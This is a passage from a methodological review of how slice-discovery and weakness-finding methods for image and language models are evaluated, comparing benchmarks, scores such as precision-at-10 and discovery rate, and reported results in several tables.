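Extra groups can raise the score, because each one is another chance of a good match. If a slice holds 10% of the images and a method fills its groups at random, the expected precision-at-10 is 0.10 with one group, 0.15 with two and 0.30 with twenty.

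The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across slices. A score of 0.5 can mean that the method matched half the slices perfectly and missed the rest, or that every best match was half wrong. SpotCheck, with its threshold of 0.8, would give at most 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Results on the Domino benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier methods on 1,235 settings with trained models. Domino identified the true slices in 36% of them, and the earlier methods in at most 23%. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that InfEmbed scored higher than Domino, and Yu and colleagues reported the same of their own method, MCSD, on the 886 publicly available settings.

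| | Correlation, precision-at-10 | Rare, precision-at-10 | Noisy label, precision-at-10 | Correlation, average precision | Rare, average precision | Noisy label, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

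Standard average precision covers the whole ranking. It takes the share of correct images up to each true member of the slice, adds these shares together, and divides the sum by the size of the slice. A member that the method never returns counts as zero, so the hypothetical group of ten images would score 0.01 instead of 1.0. On noisy-label slices, MCSD's score drops from 0.61 to 0.38, so its groups are much more accurate at the top of the ranking than further down.

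In Wang and colleagues' test of natural images, Domino did clearly best on noisy-label slices, with 0.60 against 0.40 for rare slices, but in this table it does equally well on both. MCSD shows no difference either, although Spotlight and PlaneSpot still do better on noisy-label slices. The difficulty of a slice type therefore seems to depend on the method and the details of the test, even when the benchmark and the score have the same names.

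### A second score that is not recall

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "black bill" or "forest", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the images the model misclassified, finds the concepts that most affect its predictions and clusters the images by what the model predicted for them.

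Besides precision-at-10, Konforti and colleagues report matched ground-truth group frequency. This is the blindspot precision of the best-matching group, computed over all its members instead of the top ten. They describe it as the proportion of samples from the true slice within its matched group, which could be mistaken for recall, but their formula divides by the size of the returned group. The next table gives both scores for one of their two types of concept bottleneck model, with precision-at-10 first.

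| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

The second number is a useful addition. On the digits, 40% of the top images in Domino's best groups were correct matches, but only 2% of all the images in those groups were, so someone who looked past the first ten would have been badly misled.

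Neither number measures how much of a slice the method found. Konforti and colleagues leave that out on purpose. They argue that a score that rewards putting a whole slice in one group can hide distinct failures within it, such as those on young blond men and on blond men with rosy cheeks. They accept that their score may favour many small groups. Their argument is a good reason not to require a single group, but it doesn't apply to SpotCheck's recall, which adds up all the groups that belong to a blindspot and so doesn't penalise a method for splitting one.

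CB-SLICE would have low recall in any case, because it groups only errors. The Waterbirds validation set has 155 land birds on water, and the model gets 80.6% of them right. CB-SLICE could therefore find only about 30, or 19% of the slice, which is too few to count as a discovery under SpotCheck's rules at any threshold that Plumb and colleagues used. It is reasonable not to count the other 125 birds as failures, but a developer who sees only the 30 errors can't tell that the model is usually right about land birds on water. This is the same problem as with the zebras and people.

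Discarding the images that the model classified correctly also helps precision. Land birds on water make up 4% of the validation images but roughly 32% of the model's errors, so even a random handful of errors would contain many of them. Konforti and colleagues attribute much of their lead to this step. The methods also returned different numbers of groups on Waterbirds, ten for CB-SLICE and two for Spotlight. Spotlight's number was chosen by how cleanly the images separated into clusters, regardless of whether the method found errors. Spotlight's scores near zero are therefore weak evidence against it.

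### Whether the known slices were failures

Konforti and colleagues publish accuracy for each group of images, which can be used to check afterwards whether the blindspots were induced. The results vary widely.

| Known slice | Accuracy of an ordinary network on it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 95.6% | 98.9% on other men |
| Land birds on water (Waterbirds) | 83.2% | 99.4% on land birds on land |
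| Cats outdoors (MetaShift) | 68.0% | 96.4% on cats indoors |
| Two twos (MNIST-Sum) | 0.0% | 84.8% or more on all but one of the other pairs |

The exception in the last row is the other planted failure, two ones that are not coloured red. The ordinary network gets 35.7% of these cases right, and both concept bottleneck models get none right.

A three-point gap for blond men would fail every induction check described earlier. Domino still scored 0.61 on CelebA with this network, and the match with blond men contributes half of that score. The gap is real with the concept bottleneck models, at 20 and 27 points.

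The paper defines the other CelebA slice as women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy table divides women by lipstick. The ordinary network correctly classifies 99.8% of women with lipstick and 95.1% of women without. Since makeup and lipstick usually go together, either the definition should say "without heavy makeup" or the test rewards methods for finding women on whom the model does well.

Scores for the same method on the same dataset can also differ widely between papers. *GH-ESD* reports a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 to 0.72. One likely reason is that the papers used different images. In the official validation set, land birds appear on water as often as on land. Konforti and colleagues resampled it to the training data's proportions, in which land birds on water are rare, and a rare slice is harder to match.

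### Detecting and outlining objects

An object detector can find one bicycle in a photograph and miss another, so a slice has to consist of objects instead of whole images. *GH-ESD* builds its benchmark from slices of this kind, using natural failures that experts defined and annotators labelled. It then replaces every prediction outside those slices with the correct answer. The remaining errors all belong to a known slice, so a reported group that matches no known slice is a false discovery.

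This completes the list of failures and, unlike simulated predictions, keeps real errors inside the slices. It also makes the search easier, because it removes the many scattered mistakes that a method would in practice have to separate from systematic failures.

*GH-ESD* first uses a language model to describe conditions that may cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

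| | Precision-at-5 | Precision-at-10 | Precision-at-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD beats HiBug2 by 0.10 at ten images, a seemingly modest improvement. The difference is far larger when the paper compares each method's list of descriptions with the experts' list.

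| | Descriptions returned | Share related to a true slice | True slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GH-ESD | 102 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

These two shares are close to a discovery rate and a false discovery rate. HiBug2's list contains roughly 2,300 false descriptions and GH-ESD's about 27. At a minute per description, reading HiBug2's full list would take 61 hours, and reading GH-ESD's would take under two. Precision-at-10 does not reflect this difference because it uses only the best match for each true slice.

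The shares depend on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged whether each description was related to a true slice. The same model had written GH-ESD's descriptions, so it may well have matched its own phrasing more readily. Being related is also a loose standard, which could have helped HiBug2's many short combinations of tags. A difference this large would probably remain without these two problems, but the exact figures could change considerably with another judge.

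*GH-ESD* does not use recall as its main score, because recall depends on the rule for matching returned groups to true slices. But precision also depends on that rule, since someone has to choose which group to compare with which slice. Reporting recall under two or three matching rules would be more informative than leaving it out.

When GH-ESD used only descriptions that the language model proposed from general knowledge of the task, rather than from the dataset, its precision-at-10 was 0.62, practically the same as HiBug2's. Descriptions drawn from the dataset scored 0.21 alone, and the two kinds together scored 0.73. Many of the experts' slices are apparently failures that one could guess, such as partly hidden objects. Johnson and colleagues' participants also described real failures a third of the time after looking at random errors. A test of discovery should therefore include some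 failures that nobody would think of in advance.

Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested slice discovery on medical image segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as an organ or a tumour, in *SEG4SEG*. They first sorted the possible sources of systematic error into categories, which nobody had done for this task. They then adapted slice-discovery methods and tried them on four types of controlled failure and two real cases, with explicit criteria for success. The adapted methods identified systematic errors without manual annotations. Using both kinds of case is sensible, because the controlled failures have a known answer and the real ones show whether a method also works on failures that nobody created deliberately.

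### Scoring without a list of true slices

*HiBug2* holds that error slices have no ground truth, and some researchers have looked for scores that do without it. Yu and colleagues proposed manifold compactness, which measures whether the members of a group are close neighbours. They compute an embedding of every image with CLIP or a similar network and link each image to its k nearest neighbours. With qᵢⱼ equal to 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise, the compactness of a group H is

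MC(H) = (1/|H|) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of images in H. The result is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. Larger groups tend to contain more neighbours, so Yu and colleagues cut all the methods' groups to the same size before comparing them.

The compactness measure was tested on groups with obvious meanings. In samples of equal size from CelebA, compactness rose as the description became narrower, from 0.07 for everybody to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women. The variance of the embeddings, a simpler measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen, and was larger for blond men than for blond people in general.

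On the Domino benchmark, compactness and precision-at-10 ranked the four methods in the same order for rare and noisy-label slices. For correlation slices, the two measures differed only in the order of Spotlight and Domino. Spotlight had more compact groups (4.78 against 4.14), but Domino had higher precision (0.36 against 0.32). The measures therefore agreed on 17 of the 18 pairwise comparisons (six pairs of methods for each of the three slice types).

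This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because MCSD chooses its groups by maximising a weighted sum of the model's loss and compactness, so it was almost certain to do well on the measure. Without MCSD, 8 of 9 comparisons agree, and they involve only three methods. The agreement is also for averages over hundreds of settings, so a compact group in a single model may still match no true slice.

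The methods' ranking did not carry over to other data. On chest X-rays of ill patients, PlaneSpot's group was more than twice as compact as Domino's, although PlaneSpot came last throughout the benchmark. Because compactness depends on the embedding, a group can score well for any resemblance that the embedding network picks up, even one unrelated to the model's errors. Yu and colleagues therefore also report the model's accuracy on each group. The two scores can show that a group is incoherent or that the model does well on it, but they cannot reveal a failure that the method missed.

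Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, judged groups by how much the model's performance differed between them and by whether the patients' records could explain what their members had in common. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on 178,684 chest X-rays and divided the separate test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray. They concluded that slice discovery exposes larger gaps than the usual analysis.

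The comparison is not quite fair, because their method uses the model's predictions to form the groups. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the model classified almost every heart as enlarged, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy there was therefore close to the share of patients who had enlarged hearts, about 61%. The group mostly collects X-rays that the model classified as positive, and the low accuracy doesn't identify a kind of patient or picture on which the model fails.

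Bissoto and colleagues list positive predictions as a defining feature of the three least accurate groups. Accuracy in the other groups runs from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than for the groups based on records. Two of the three also have other features, such as pacemakers or female patients, so they may still point to real weaknesses. Testing the model on new X-rays of women with support devices, for example, would show whether one of these groups does.

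The records also left much unexplained. Bissoto and colleagues describe several groups partly or wholly as "unknown", and two groups with similar descriptions differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model found. They suggest that experts examine such cases. Such a group could be a real discovery that no column in the records captures, or an accident of the clustering, and the score can't be used to distinguish the two without a known answer.

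### Planted weaknesses in language models

The same problem arises for language models, with written questions in place of images. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's results on every question of a benchmark to list the model's weaknesses in words. On a mathematics benchmark, for instance, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

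The EvalTree method has a language model describe the skill each question requires. It groups similar skills, then splits each group into smaller ones until every branch of the tree ends in a single question. Working down from the top, it tests whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below a chosen level. It reports a group only if accuracy is also significantly below that level on all its sufficiently large subgroups. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at simple arithmetic operations, the search skips "algebra" and continues to the narrower skill. This guards against the error described earlier, in which "elephants with people" hid a failure on elephants with riders.

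To test whether a method misses weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of a model with known weaknesses instead of training one. They wrote a list of weaknesses and drew an artificial result for every question, with lower scores on questions that involve a listed weakness. They then compared the planted and reported weaknesses by how much their test questions overlap, so a reported weakness can match a planted one even if it is worded differently. They did not allow the reported list to be much longer than the planted one, because a method could otherwise inflate its score with many very specific descriptions.

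Drawing the results almost removes the risk of a failed induction, but a little remains if a weakness covers few questions. Suppose the artificial model answers correctly with a probability of 0.5 on a planted weakness and 0.7 elsewhere. If the weakness covers 20 questions, the model will still get 14 or more of them right about 6% of the time, and the weakness will then be invisible in the results.

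It also removes the model. That would rule out methods such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot, but EvalTree uses only the questions and the results, so it can run as it would on a real model. The errors are less realistic, however, because artificial results contain only the planted weaknesses and random mistakes, while a real model's error rate may change gradually from one skill to the next.

It is also hard to decide which questions belong to a weakness. Zeng and colleagues had a language model decide this from the weakness's description. They note that a rival method, TextDiff, used the same procedure to choose its weaknesses, which gave it an unfair advantage because a method shouldn't have access to the sorting procedure used to test it. If the procedure sorts some questions wrongly, the same mistakes can affect both the planted failures and the scoring, and a high overlap would not reveal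 them.

Zeng and colleagues added two tests on real models. The first checks for false discoveries by measuring how badly the model does on new questions that fit the reported weaknesses. A method could still do well on this test by reporting one extreme weakness and missing the rest. The second test uses the reported weaknesses to choose further training data. On the mathematics benchmark, data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree reported improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematical reasoning in general. This shows that EvalTree's list was useful, although it may still have been incomplete.

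Madras and colleagues used a similar design when they tested DISCO in 2026 on artificial regions, with known answers and no trained model, but they reported coverage and false discoveries separately. An overlap score combines the two, so a reader can't tell whether a method with a middling score missed real weaknesses or reported false ones.

### The tests compared

| Test | Source of the known failures | Score | Are misses visible? | Are false discoveries visible? | Can induction fail? |
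|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck | Wrong labels in drawn images | Discovery rate and false discovery rate | Yes | Yes, but only near the top of the list | Yes, though full mislabelling worked in all 50 trials |
| COCO models of Plumb and colleagues | Wrong labels in photographs | Discovery rate | Yes | No | Yes, in 25 of 90 configurations |
| Eyuboglu and colleagues | Altered training data, or simulated predictions | Precision-at-10 | Only if no group's top ten match | No | Yes with trained models, no with simulated ones |
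| Konforti and colleagues | Labelled groups, some of them planted | Precision-at-10 and precision of the whole group | Only if no group matches | No | Yes, and one slice had a gap of three points |
| *GH-ESD* | Natural errors that experts sorted | Precision-at-10, and shares judged by a language model | Yes, in the judged shares | Yes, in the judged shares | No |
| Yu and colleagues, compactness | None | Closeness of a group's members, with accuracy | No | Partly | Does not apply |
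| Bissoto and colleagues, hospital data | None | Gaps in performance and links to records | No | Partly | Does not apply |
| Zeng and colleagues | Artificial results with planted weaknesses | Overlap of questions | Yes, but mixed with false discoveries | Yes, but mixed with misses | Only by chance in small groups |
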